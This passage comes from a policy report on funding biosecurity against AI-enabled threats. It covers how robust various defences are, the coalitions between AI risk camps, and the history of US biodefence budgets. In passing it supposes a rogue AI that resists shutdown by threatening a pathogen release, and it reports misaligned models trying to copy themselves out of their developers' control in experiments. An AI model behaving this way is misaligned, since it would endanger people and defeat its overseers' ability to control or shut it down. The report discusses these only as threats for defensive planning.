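A third problem is that popular measures may already have other funders. The Pandemic Fund (2026), which finances preparedness in poorer countries, allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects in February. Coefficient Giving expects to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity this year and wants to "spend more and spend faster". According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants from a programme covering biology, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young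 people.

These totals describe whole fields, and a field can be well funded while parts of it get almost nothing. Hardly anyone works on securing benchtop DNA synthesisers, for example. The donor needs to know what the next million dollars would do for a particular item, which may differ greatly from what the average million has done for biosecurity.

Finally, a measure that is robust to different attackers may not be robust to different methods of attack. Demski's objection, that a superintelligence would use another method, applies less to weaker attackers. A lone misuser who can't get a pathogen may turn to a gun, which would usually kill far fewer people than a pandemic, so the defence keeps most of its value. It keeps less of its value against a state, which still has missiles if it gives up on a pathogen.

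Suppose that 25 of every 100 possible AI catastrophes would begin with a pathogen, and that biosecurity would stop ten of those. If the AI then succeeded by other means in six of the ten cases, biosecurity would have prevented four of the 100 catastrophes. That could still be worth a great deal, but it would be wrong to credit biosecurity with all ten in a budget paper.

Defences may have some value even if no attack takes place. Rob Wiblin suggested to Snyder-Beattie that a rogue AI could resist being shut down just by threatening to release a pathogen. Snyder-Beattie, like Buterin, thought good defences would make bioweapons less attractive to an AI. The defences would also weaken the AI's bargaining position, unless it could make an equally frightening threat.

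### Two other candidates

People also describe the security of AI model weights as robust. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and strip out its safeguards. Better security could stop a state from stealing a model it couldn't build, and keep a stolen model from reaching lone misusers. It might also stop a misaligned AI from copying itself to outside computers, which models have tried to do in controlled experiments, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

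Weight security loses much of its value against misusers once an equally capable model is public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that publication is irreversible. If open models catch up after a year, preventing a theft gives at most a year of protection. Coefficient Giving is interested in research on how quickly open models are catching up in abilities relevant to bioweapons, which would help to estimate the value of both weight security and biosecurity. Weight security also cannot prevent harm by a model that its own developer is running. The Singapore Consensus notes that companies now use their most capable models internally, without external oversight, to build new models and to automate safety checks.

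Defending critical software means finding and fixing flaws in the programs that run hospitals, power stations, banks and other essential services. The US defence research agency DARPA pays for a project to translate old code from the programming language C into Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. The International AI Safety Report says that Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly foiled an attempt in 2025 to exploit a flaw. But attackers can also use tools that find flaws, so the benefit depends on who finds each flaw first and how fast the owner repairs it.

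This work also supports biosecurity, since DNA screening and outbreak detection run on software. Buterin's case for defensive technology assumes that an AI can't hack every city's defences at once.

| | Biosecurity | Security of model weights | Defence of critical software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone misuser | Helps against biological attacks | Helps until a similar model is public | Helps against hacking |
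| State | Helps somewhat | Helps if the state can't build its own model | Helps against hacking |
| Misaligned AI | Helps mainly while the AI needs people | Makes escape harder, but not harm from inside the company | Makes it harder to seize outside systems |
| Benefit without an AI attack | Fewer deaths from natural outbreaks | Safer trade secrets | Less ordinary cybercrime |
| Ways round it | Other weapons | Open models, or building a new one | Pathogens, physical attack, deceiving staff |
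| Others with a reason to pay | Governments, large foundations | AI companies | Governments, large companies |

Biosecurity has the best-documented benefit if AI never attacks, because pandemics have killed millions of people. Securing model weights does more against an AI that would not use biology. Software defence has ordinary benefits too, but large companies have a strong reason to pay for it themselves. Zaremba therefore expects the OpenAI Foundation to concentrate on organisations that can't afford good cyber defences. Securing a small water company may be a much better buy than securing a bank, which a donor would miss by comparing biosecurity with the average dollar spent on software security.

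### Reasons to fund a portfolio

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, explains in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) why the organisation spread its money across causes. He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. He would put substantial money behind each worldview that seems highly plausible, provided that giving everything to one of them would bring sharply diminishing returns.

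He roughly guesses that, for causes such as AI risk, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a tenth of the budget would achieve 5 units of good in the best of ten causes and 1 unit in each of the other nine. Giving the whole budget to the best cause would achieve 2 × 5 = 10 units, while splitting it equally would achieve 5 + 9 = 14. Concentrating the money is better than an equal split only if the best cause is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

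At the same rate of diminishing returns, doubling the money for one cause increases the result by about 23%. For an officer choosing only between biosecurity and other AI safety work, an equal split therefore beats giving everything to the better cause, unless that cause is more than about 4.3 times as good as the other. This is a fairly strong argument for funding both, but it depends on Karnofsky's guess. Respirators, for instance, don't follow his curve, because the value of another one drops sharply only once every essential worker has one.

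Karnofsky also imagines people with different values making a deal before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money should spend some of it on what matters most to each of the others. This argument for diversification is weaker here, because people who disagree about AI and pandemics often all want fewer deaths and differ mainly about the facts. Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversification to someone who gives $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better. A small donor can fund the best work that larger funders have left unfunded.

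Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), reach a similar conclusion by dividing the path to extinction into three stages. The chance of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g, and resilience lowers e. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, p is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves p. Cutting c by five percentage points would do that, but cutting g by five points would remove only a quarter of the risk. Planners should therefore ask which of the three they can halve most cheaply. As the cheap opportunities at one stage run out, another stage becomes the better buy, so a large enough budget should cover all three.

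The formula also shows when not to spend on a stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid, where any catastrophe would almost certainly be global. Because g is so close to 100%, they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food instead of on response. A far superior AI may be a similar case. If hardly any response could contain it, the money should go mainly to preventing misalignment, which is the job of other AI safety work. Against human attackers and a limited AI, spending on any of the three stages can help, and most of the measures in a biosecurity budget belong to prevention or response.

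Their analysis doesn't settle how to divide money between AI and pandemics, because they explicitly leave aside allocation between different risks and don't model how one layer affects another. An AI that disabled outbreak detection while it released a pathogen would break two layers at once. They also count only extinction, so a takeover that left people alive would not count towards p.

The International AI Safety Report, guided by more than 100 experts, argues more broadly for societal resilience, which it describes as the ability of societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from AI. It lists DNA screening as a way to resist a biological attack, early detection as a way to absorb one, and stockpiled medicines as a way to recover. For cyberattacks, the equivalents include checking systems for weaknesses, isolating infected networks and keeping offline backups.

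This supports funding several kinds of defence but gives no basis for ranking them. The experts found little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI, and the examples they list come from older dangers. They also note that resilience funding is small compared with investment in AI, citing $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024, but a donor can't tell from that comparison what more resilience would achieve.

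Support for "resilience" isn't necessarily support for biosecurity. The Singapore Consensus opens its chapter on societal resilience with three other concerns: AI's diffuse effects on society, AI agents that interact online, and companies' internal use of their own models.

### A checklist for comparing robust options

1. Robust to what? List attackers and their weapons separately, and weight each combination by the harm it could do.
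2. Compared with what? Include at least one option outside biology, and ask the same questions about it.
3. At what scale? The first respirator for each essential worker is worth far more than the third, so compare the next million dollars in each programme.
4. Funded by whom? Find out who would pay for this particular item if you didn't, and what they would buy instead.
5. What would change the ranking? Participants in a workshop summarised by Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, preferred measurable "if–then" thresholds to broad scenarios. A foundation could decide now that if an open model matches the best closed ones on a test of help with bioweapons, it will move money from weight security to DNA screening and respirators. If a government buys respirators for all its essential workers, the foundation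 will stop buying them.

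## Finding agreement between misuse, misalignment and AI ethics camps

A national biosecurity programme needs votes, unlike a foundation, which can buy respirators without anyone else's approval. The programme's opponents will exploit any disagreement among its supporters. Experts on AI risk often disagree, so an official who wants a biosecurity budget to last has to find out which groups would back it, which items each would want, and what each would give up in return.

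### Who is in each camp

The misuse camp fears what people will do with AI. It includes Guerra and Nevo at RAND, and NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, who calls compulsory DNA screening "a practical, effective solution". The misalignment camp, whose best-known members include Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, fears what AI will do by itself. The ethics camp is more concerned about the harm that companies, governments and armies already do with AI, such as mass surveillance, discrimination and errors in choosing military targets. It includes Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal.

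Many people belong to more than one camp. Amodei, for example, worries about both misuse and misalignment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are close to the ethics camp but also say that the risk of bioweapons is real. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to spread gradually and stay under human control. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophes do.

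### How much agreement is enough

A group can decline to oppose a measure, endorse it in public, or give something up for it, such as money, staff time or one of its own requests. A group gives up little by endorsing a measure, so an official should find out what each camp would sacrifice for it.

One way to find agreement is to ask someone from each camp to divide an imaginary $100 million across a list that includes three biosecurity measures and the camp's own priority. That priority might be safeguards on AI models for the misuse camp, alignment research for the misalignment camp, and protection from AI surveillance for the ethics camp. The answers below are invented and given in millions of dollars.

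| Item | Misuse | Misalignment | Ethics | Least that any camp would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Outbreak detection | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Clean air and respirators | 20 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| The camp's own priority | 20 | 65 | 40 | – |

If people were asked only whether they supported each biosecurity measure, everyone would say yes to all three. But only $30 million of the $100 million would go to the same things whichever camp was in charge. A joint proposal for much more than that shared $30 million would require at least one camp to give up spending it prefers.

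The June 2026 open letter on DNA screening is a real test of whether the camps agree. FAI helped to organise the letter, which describes its signatories as "experts with a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy". Kapoor signed alongside the heads of rival AI companies, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Quartz (2026) also names as a signatory Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, which has released many models for anyone to download.

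The letter is weaker evidence of sacrifice because its requests would put no duty on AI companies. According to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, the signatories ask Congress to make DNA companies screen their orders and keep records of them. Two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed, and their support counts for more because they would have to comply. Even so, a manufacturer that already screens would benefit from a law that made its competitors do the same.

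### What the misuse and misalignment camps want first

Biosecurity institutes usually ask for several layers of defence. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts converged on DNA screening and on safeguards and access controls for AI models. Many were confident that the risk can be meaningfully reduced today, even though nobody can measure exactly how much AI helps an attacker. These institutes seldom want AI development to stop. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told the US government that its advice was meant to preserve America's lead in AI while keeping the technology from malicious actors. The Belfer Center warns that overreaching regulation could slow medical research.

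Kokotajlo thinks the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, however much time defenders get, although misalignment in weaker ones may be tolerable. On his view, then, biosecurity supplements alignment rather than replacing it.

His team's latest proposal reflects that order. *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, imagines a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, after a cautious decade spent solving alignment. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) summarises the plan in five points, which cover slowing AI down, the deal, monitoring computing power, deterrence, and how fast AI would still progress. None of the five is about biosecurity, though the full plan is much longer.

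Yet people who want to delay superintelligence have a special reason to fund biosecurity, because a longer delay also gives states and people who misuse AI more time to cause a biological catastrophe. An official could offer the misalignment camp a fair bargain in which it supports biosecurity in return for a longer and safer delay.

### What the sceptics accept

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse should lie "downstream" of AI models, where an attacker has to act. In their example of fraudulent email, a request for a persuasive message can look the same whether the user is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than a model that refuses. For bioweapons, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends acting when an attacker tries to obtain materials.

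*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls for better DNA screening, tracking of access to dangerous materials, AI tools that assess the risk of new compounds, and trusted experts who look for gaps in these defences. They write that such measures "help regardless of whether biorisks are from AI". They also expect defences against misuse to protect people from misaligned AI. Kokotajlo would accept this only for weaker systems.

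They classify early warning systems and defences against known AI risks as "no regret" policies, meaning that the policies will help however AI develops. They support only that claim. They don't compare the benefits with the costs, so an official would still have to show them that a particular purchase is worth its price.

How an official argues for biosecurity also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit calculations based on the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, because they think such estimates have no sound basis. They would be glad if fear of AI led governments to fix their neglect of pandemic prevention. But they think that relabelling old dangers as AI risks, and then favouring measures aimed at AI, would be highly counterproductive.

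### The joint essay with the *AI 2027* authors

Narayanan and Kapoor have also looked for common ground with their main opponents. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement between them "paradigmatic", because Kokotajlo's team expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and thinks the results would overturn most predictions about its limits. In July 2025 several of the people involved tried to identify strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop, and were surprised that they couldn't. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought the two groups together and drafted Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both groups revised until everyone accepted it.

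The essay sets out 11 points of agreement, including that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should rely on it as the only line of defence, and that current AIs should not control critical systems. It also calls for independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

The essay contains very little about resilience, though. It suggests that using AI widely may help defenders respond to "cyber-attacks and other AI-enabled threats", and that governments can help when someone other than an AI company has to put the defences in place. It never mentions biosecurity, pandemics or vaccines. An official can fairly cite it as evidence that the two sides would accept several layers of defence, but it doesn't show that either side would fund outbreak detection.

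### Why the ethics camp distrusts talk of AI bioweapons

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers have focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected military uses of AI that already endanger civilians. They cite three systems that Israel used to help choose targets in Gaza, which they say contributed to a significant civilian death toll. Although these were not general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, contractors now offer such models to armed forces, and companies train them on personal data that could help an army find and track people.

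The paper argues persuasively that rules on AI have given too little attention to military surveillance. Its claim that fear of bioweapons caused this is less persuasive, since governments have their own reasons to exempt their armed forces. Nothing in its argument counts against vaccines or clean air. It objects to how public attention is used, and an official can answer much of this objection by justifying the programme with influenza and COVID-19 instead of an imagined AI attack.

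People who care about present injustice also have good reasons to want biosecurity. Most of the extra lives that a COVID-19 vaccine ready within 100 days would have saved were in lower-middle-income countries. People in crowded housing can't easily isolate, and care home residents can't choose whom they share air with. A proposal to clean the air in care homes and poor schools first, and to reserve vaccine doses for countries that can't outbid rich ones, would give the ethics camp something it values. Without such terms, the same budget might mostly protect people who are already well protected.

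### The argument about evidence

Some critics question whether the danger is real. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public studies and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. Kapoor co-wrote the paper, as did several employees of Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that would have to follow any new rules.

The review found a serious flaw in an alarming early exercise in which small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack. The exercise had no comparison group of similar students using only the internet. RAND made that comparison with 45 people and OpenAI with 100, half of them biologists with PhDs. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for the people with AI. But these studies tested plans and information, not laboratory work, so Peppin and colleagues asked for research on the whole chain of steps,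 from an attacker's first idea to a release.

Hong and colleagues have since tested part of that chain in a real laboratory and found no clear benefit for novices, which fits the review's doubts. But AI's high scores on virology tests and Anthropic's precautionary ratings of its newer models count against those doubts. The review's reassurance about current models is therefore out of date, but its request for studies of the whole chain is still sound. The review also says that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk.

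*Five Things* describes interviews by Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. The group had used ordinary chatbots to help design weapons and attacks, and found the companies' restrictions manageable. It did not rule out biological weapons but was probably not pursuing them. For the misuse camp, this is proof that terrorists already use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it shows how little a model's refusals achieve. Both readings support funding defences outside the models.

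### Open-weight models

The camps disagree most about models that anyone can download. RAND wants better safeguards for these models because people can easily remove the existing ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful models to be widely available, so that defenders and independent researchers can use them and no company gains too much power. They also warn that if everyone depends on one model, a single flaw exposes everyone. They concede that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control.

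*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* estimates that public models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can't delay public access for long. It also notes that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, which now protects online banking. But even a delay of a few months is useful if it applies to every new model. With a permanent lag of four months, defenders would have four months' warning of each new danger before it reached the public. Whether that warning justifies the restrictions depends on whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

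Khlaaf and colleagues also doubt that keeping a model's weights private achieves much, because attackers can extract training data and parameters by querying the model. Their doubt goes too far, since an attack they cite on a commercial language model recovered only part of the model. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that hostility to open-source AI has its own risks, though he might seem a natural supporter of restrictions.

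A new technique might narrow the disagreement. According to *Five Things*, Anthropic and the company AE Studio have trained a model so that its knowledge of virology sits in a separate compartment, which the developer can remove. The knowledge was then harder to restore than after an older method of making models forget. A company could publish the model without that compartment and give the complete version to approved laboratories. But this would do nothing about models that are already public, and *AI as Normal Technology* generally opposes restrictions such as removing these abilities. An official shouldn't make a joint proposal depend on settling this dispute.

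### Surveillance and secrecy

Buterin wants most defences to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down every wolf, partly because a powerful AI could take over a system built to watch everybody. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where possible, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour. In biosecurity, clean air and respirators protect potential victims, while monitoring what people ask chatbots helps find attackers.

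The ethics camp is likely to accept biosecurity defences such as DNA order screening more readily than real-time monitoring of chatbots, which means scanning the questions of millions of innocent people. *Mind the Gap* warns that governments can buy personal data from companies when they would otherwise need a warrant to get it, and suggests limiting the purposes for which anyone may pass such data on. DNA order records could raise the same problem, so a screening law could allow investigators to open them only for a biosecurity case and with a court order, and set a date for deleting them.

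People divide along different lines over secrecy. Biosecurity specialists want to hide which DNA suppliers have weak screening and how dangerous tests were done. The Asterisk essay argues that companies should publish safety results and incidents quickly. Peppin and colleagues complained that when Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from an early model, it gave neither the number of participants nor enough detail to judge the statistics. A workable rule would be to publish each study's size, comparison group and main result, and to show the hazardous details to independent reviewers whom each camp helped choose.

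### Who pays

Most of the disputed measures cost different groups money. AI companies pay for limits on models, DNA suppliers and their customers pay for screening, and taxpayers buy most vaccines and respirators. Narayanan and Kapoor think one advantage of resilience is that it does not impose costs on AI companies. Someone in the ethics camp could reasonably ask why the public should pay for a danger that profitable companies have increased.

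A small levy on AI companies is one possible answer. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay $50 million a year. The levy would best suit DNA screening, which the risk of natural disease can't justify. The public already has reasons to pay for outbreak detection and clean air, so charging AI companies for the whole programme would be hard to defend. A levy would also show whether the AI executives who signed the letter would support a measure that costs their companies money.

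### Drafting a joint proposal

1. Begin with ordinary disease. Give the expected losses from natural pandemics first, and mention AI as a reason to act sooner and spend more.
2. Keep the main list short. Outbreak detection, vaccines, respirators, clean air and DNA screening have the best chance of support from every camp. Put open-weight models and chatbot monitoring in separate proposals, so that a fight over them can't sink the rest.
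3. Let each camp give its own reasons. Nobody should have to sign a statement about the probability of an AI takeover in order to support better ventilation.
4. Adopt cheap features that matter greatly to one camp. Manual switches on germicidal lamps and offline copies of DNA records help against a misaligned AI, while strict limits on personal data answer the ethics camp.
5. Give a price and a payer for every item. Ask each group to rank the items before it sees the others' rankings, then build the proposal from what all of them would fund.
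6. State what the money does not replace. Alignment researchers and critics of military AI will be more willing to sign if the proposal promises not to take money from their work.

### Signs that support is only nominal

The easiest way to check a group's support is to read what it asks for when it writes alone. If it signs a joint letter on biosecurity but leaves the subject out of its next budget request, it probably doesn't object to the work but won't push for it. An official can also ask how many hours the group's staff will spend on the bill. If the answer is none, the group is unlikely to help when a committee starts cutting the budget.

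Support that depends on somebody else paying is also weak. The official could check for this by offering an AI company a version of the proposal that includes the levy, or a DNA supplier one that requires independent tests. A counter-offer with a smaller number suggests real interest, whereas a request for further study with no date is usually a refusal.

Vague language can also hide disagreement. Almost everyone supports "resilience", but Narayanan and Kapoor use the word for a free press and fair labour markets as well as for technical defences. Three groups could all endorse resilience but have no shared biosecurity budget to defend, because one means newspapers, another computer security and the third vaccines. Before counting a group as an ally, the official should therefore ask what it would fund first and cut last.

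## Turning a plan into money: ambitions and appropriations since COVID-19

Allies can bring a proposal to legislators, but it must get through several more decisions before there is money to spend on equipment such as respirators. Most large American proposals since COVID-19 have failed at one of those decisions. Friedrichs (2026), who led the White House pandemic office under President Biden, wrote *American Biodefense* with a working group at CSIS. He points out that every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats and that Congress has fully funded none of them.

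### Where the money disappears

A plan describes what a government wants to do and roughly what it would cost, but it is not binding. In the United States, the president then sends Congress a budget request, which may cover all of the plan or very little of it. Congress passes authorisation laws, which create programmes, set their powers and often cap their spending, and separate appropriation laws, which provide the money, usually for one fiscal year, which starts on 1 October. An agency then has to spend the money by signing contracts or paying grants.

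A plan can succeed at one stage and still fail at the next. In December 2022 Congress authorised a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, but by 2025 a new administration had left it with almost no staff.

Losses at the last stage, after contracts are signed, are the easiest to miss because appropriations figures still include the money. BARDA, the US agency that pays companies to develop medicines for emergencies, had signed contracts for mRNA vaccines with money Congress had provided. In August 2025 its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), began winding down 22 of these projects, worth almost $500 million.

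Congress can also take money back. Axios (2024) reported that a spending deal in March 2024 gave BARDA an extra $65 million and the national stockpile an extra $15 million, but cancelled $4.3 billion of COVID-19 funds that Republicans called unnecessary.

### What governments asked for and what arrived

| Date | Request or plan | Average per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Apollo Program for Biodefense: about $10 billion a year | $10 billion | No programme of that size |
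| March 2021 | American Jobs Plan: $30 billion over four years | $7.5 billion | A later bill included $2.7 billion, and failed |
| June 2021 | G20 panel: $75 billion over five years | $15 billion | About $3 billion in pledges to the Pandemic Fund by the end of 2024 |
| September 2021 | American Pandemic Preparedness Plan: $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years | $6.5–9.3 billion | Depended at first on the same failed bill |
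| March 2022 | US budget request for 2023: $88.2 billion over five years | $17.6 billion | None of the multi-year money |
| March 2023 | US budget request for 2024: $20 billion over five years | $4 billion | None of the multi-year money |
| June 2023 | UK Biological Security Strategy: about £1.5 billion a year | £1.5 billion | Mostly existing budgets |

Adding up the American figures would involve double counting, because each request was largely a new attempt to pay for the same work. The most optimistic request came from outside government. *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior officials, said that about $10 billion a year would end the era of pandemic threats by 2030.

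President Biden's first proposal was part of a $2.3 trillion infrastructure plan (Common Dreams, 2021). Six months later, the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) set out detailed costs. Officials hoped to start with $15 billion from a spending bill already before Congress, according to Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found only $2.7 billion for pandemic preparation in that bill, which never became law. In The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security feared that the plan would become "a smart unfunded mandate".

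The White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) sets out a further request for $88.2 billion in mandatory funding, which needs no yearly vote once Congress has passed the law. Of this, $40 billion was for ASPR, the HHS agency that runs BARDA and the stockpile, and $28 billion was for the CDC. Some documents give the total as $81.7 billion, which is the Office of Management and Budget's figure for the health agencies alone and excludes $6.5 billion for work abroad.

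In the same month, the White House sought $22.5 billion to keep fighting COVID-19, and Congress did not meet that request either, according to the Center for American Progress. Congress was unlikely to approve four times as much to prepare for the next pandemic when it would not fully fund the response to the current one. The American Hospital Association's *Administration releases national biodefense strategy* (2022) reported that the administration repeated its preparedness request that October. By the following spring, HHS was asking for $20 billion, about a quarter of what the same four health agencies had wanted a year earlier.

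International funding has also fallen short of the plans. The G20 panel proposed $15 billion a year and wanted $10 billion of it to go through a new global fund, which would have received $50 billion over five years. The Pandemic Fund has about $3 billion in pledges, 6% of that total, and some of the pledged money may not have been paid yet. The White House had asked Congress for $4.5 billion in seed money for the fund, but in 2022 the United States pledged $450 million, a tenth of the request.

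The American plan's $65.3 billion was all on top of existing spending, whereas Britain's £1.5 billion mostly covers work its departments were already doing. In 2025 Britain did commit £1 billion of new money to a biosecurity centre at Weybridge that works on animal disease. Officials comparing two countries' plans should first find out how much of each total is new.

### American budgets up to December 2026

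Three budget lines show what Congress has provided for medicines and supplies: BARDA, the national stockpile, and Project BioShield, which buys finished medicines for use in an attack. Congress gave them a combined $2.37 billion for 2022. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the 2026 deal lists $1 billion for BARDA, $850 million for BioShield and $1 billion for the stockpile, a total of $2.85 billion. That is $480 million more than in 2022, though inflation probably accounts for over half of the increase. The $480 million is about 6% of the $8 billion a year that the 2022 request would have added for ASPR.

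Even keeping funding at that level required Congress to reject most of the cuts the Trump administration proposed for 2026. Friedrichs reports that the administration's request would have cut $3.4 billion from a biodefence total of $30.3 billion, which covers many departments, and that the administration sought to cut BARDA by 35%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, the bill that funds HHS came out 29.9% above the president's request. But the government had shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the full-year law came only in early 2026, four months into the fiscal year, which left agencies eight months to sign contracts.

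Wastewater surveillance is more vulnerable to budget cuts than medicines are because it expanded with emergency COVID-19 money. The White House proposed cutting funding for the CDC's national system from about $125 million a year to $25 million in 2026. The CDC's total budget can rise while wastewater testing shrinks, so a city that relies on this system should check its own grant as well as that total.

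The House and Senate have separate bills for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would add $105 million for medical countermeasures and ban the stockpile from buying Chinese supplies, which may make masks more expensive. R&D World reports that the bill would nevertheless cut ASPR's budget by $44 million overall and take $237 million from a programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies. Hospitals would then be less ready to give the extra medicines to patients.

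The Senate committee released its version in mid-November. A stopgap law keeps agencies running until 11 December 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Stopgaps generally hold spending near last year's level and prevent new programmes from starting, so they do most harm to measures that don't exist yet. If the bills slip into January, a new Congress with Democrats in control of both chambers will finish them, according to a later Holland & Knight briefing (2026).

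Money may be cancelled even after Congress has approved it. In September the White House said it would cancel a large amount of approved funding, much of it at HHS. It mainly named programmes for undocumented immigrants and minority health, but biodefence money has no special protection. The Republican who chairs the Senate committee called the move illegal. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* directs agencies to submit a spending plan within 45 days of the law's enactment, and that plan is worth reading for anyone tracking a biosecurity programme.

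The core authorities of the main preparedness law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, expired in 2023, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). Congress has kept funding the agencies, which it can do after an authorisation lapses, but companies and health departments can't be sure what powers the agencies will have. Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a renewal on 24 November 2026. The bill will expire unless it passes before this Congress ends, less than six weeks after its introduction.

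### Whether fear of AI has raised any money

Concern about AI-enabled bioweapons has changed rules more than budgets. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for screening of DNA orders from federally funded institutions, data-sharing among DNA suppliers and government tests of AI models for biological risk, but it provided no money. Less than two weeks later, HHS announced that it was cancelling mRNA vaccine projects.

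The advocates' latest proposals also include few cost figures, which an appropriations committee needs before it can put a priority into a bill. After a public meeting in June 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program. Its announcement, *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), lists what to invest in but gives no sum. In the executive summary of their August report for the Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose several new funds and institutions, also without a figure.

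The three medicine and stockpile lines grew more slowly after Congress began to worry about AI, which suggests that the worry did not drive the spending. They rose by $365 million in the budget for 2023, which Congress passed a month after ChatGPT appeared, and by only about $115 million over the next three years. Concern about AI may have helped to prevent cuts, but Congress rejected the president's proposed cuts across the whole health, labour and education bill, so there is little need for a special explanation. Neither Trahan's nor Dunn's statement on the preparedness bill mentions AI. Trahan's mentions measles and flu, and Dunn's mentions Ebola, Iran's nuclear ambitions and plague in Russia.

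Private funders have responded more to the current alarm about AI. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million for SecureBio's sewage sequencing exceeds the yearly cost of Grimm's proposed aircraft wastewater programme. In late 2025 OpenAI also backed two biodefence start-ups, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, in funding rounds of $30 million and $15 million. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants are weaker evidence of a response to AI, because it was funding the field long before the current alarm.

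These sums are still small beside public budgets. Even if all $130 million of the OpenAI Foundation's planned resilience grants went to biology, which won't happen, those grants plus Coefficient Giving's roughly $100 million for this year would equal about 8% of the three federal budget lines. Donors can pay for a pilot or a test of respirators in one town, but not for restocking the national stockpile every few years.

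### Why the money stops

American biodefence spending rose from about $700 million in 2001 to $4 billion in 2002, after the anthrax letters, and reached nearly $8 billion by 2005. This increase was the panic phase of a cycle of panic and neglect. The host of a panel at the Center for Health Security (2022) observed that the neglect usually lasts for years.

Budget rules help to explain why preparedness is easier to fund during a crisis. Congress can then pass emergency money on top of its normal limits, but in an ordinary year an extra dollar for preparedness has to come from something else in the same bill. The Senate committee has about $210 billion of base funding to divide for 2027, so an extra $8 billion for preparedness would mean taking almost 4% from schools, cancer research and everything else. Those cuts would be hard to defend, because the people affected would notice them at once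 and nobody can point to a pandemic that preparedness prevented.

Companies face a related problem because almost nobody buys biodefence products in years without a crisis. Governments are the only realistic customers for a drug against an engineered virus, and the mRNA contracts showed how quickly a government can withdraw. Some investors are in effect betting on a crisis. A start-up that has raised $30 million and spends $10 million a year has three years of funding. If the yearly chance of another COVID-scale pandemic is 3%, the chance of one occurring before the money runs out is about 9%. Those odds might suit a venture capitalist who expects most investments to fail, but a government shouldn't rely on the company still existing in year four.

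### Ways round the annual budget

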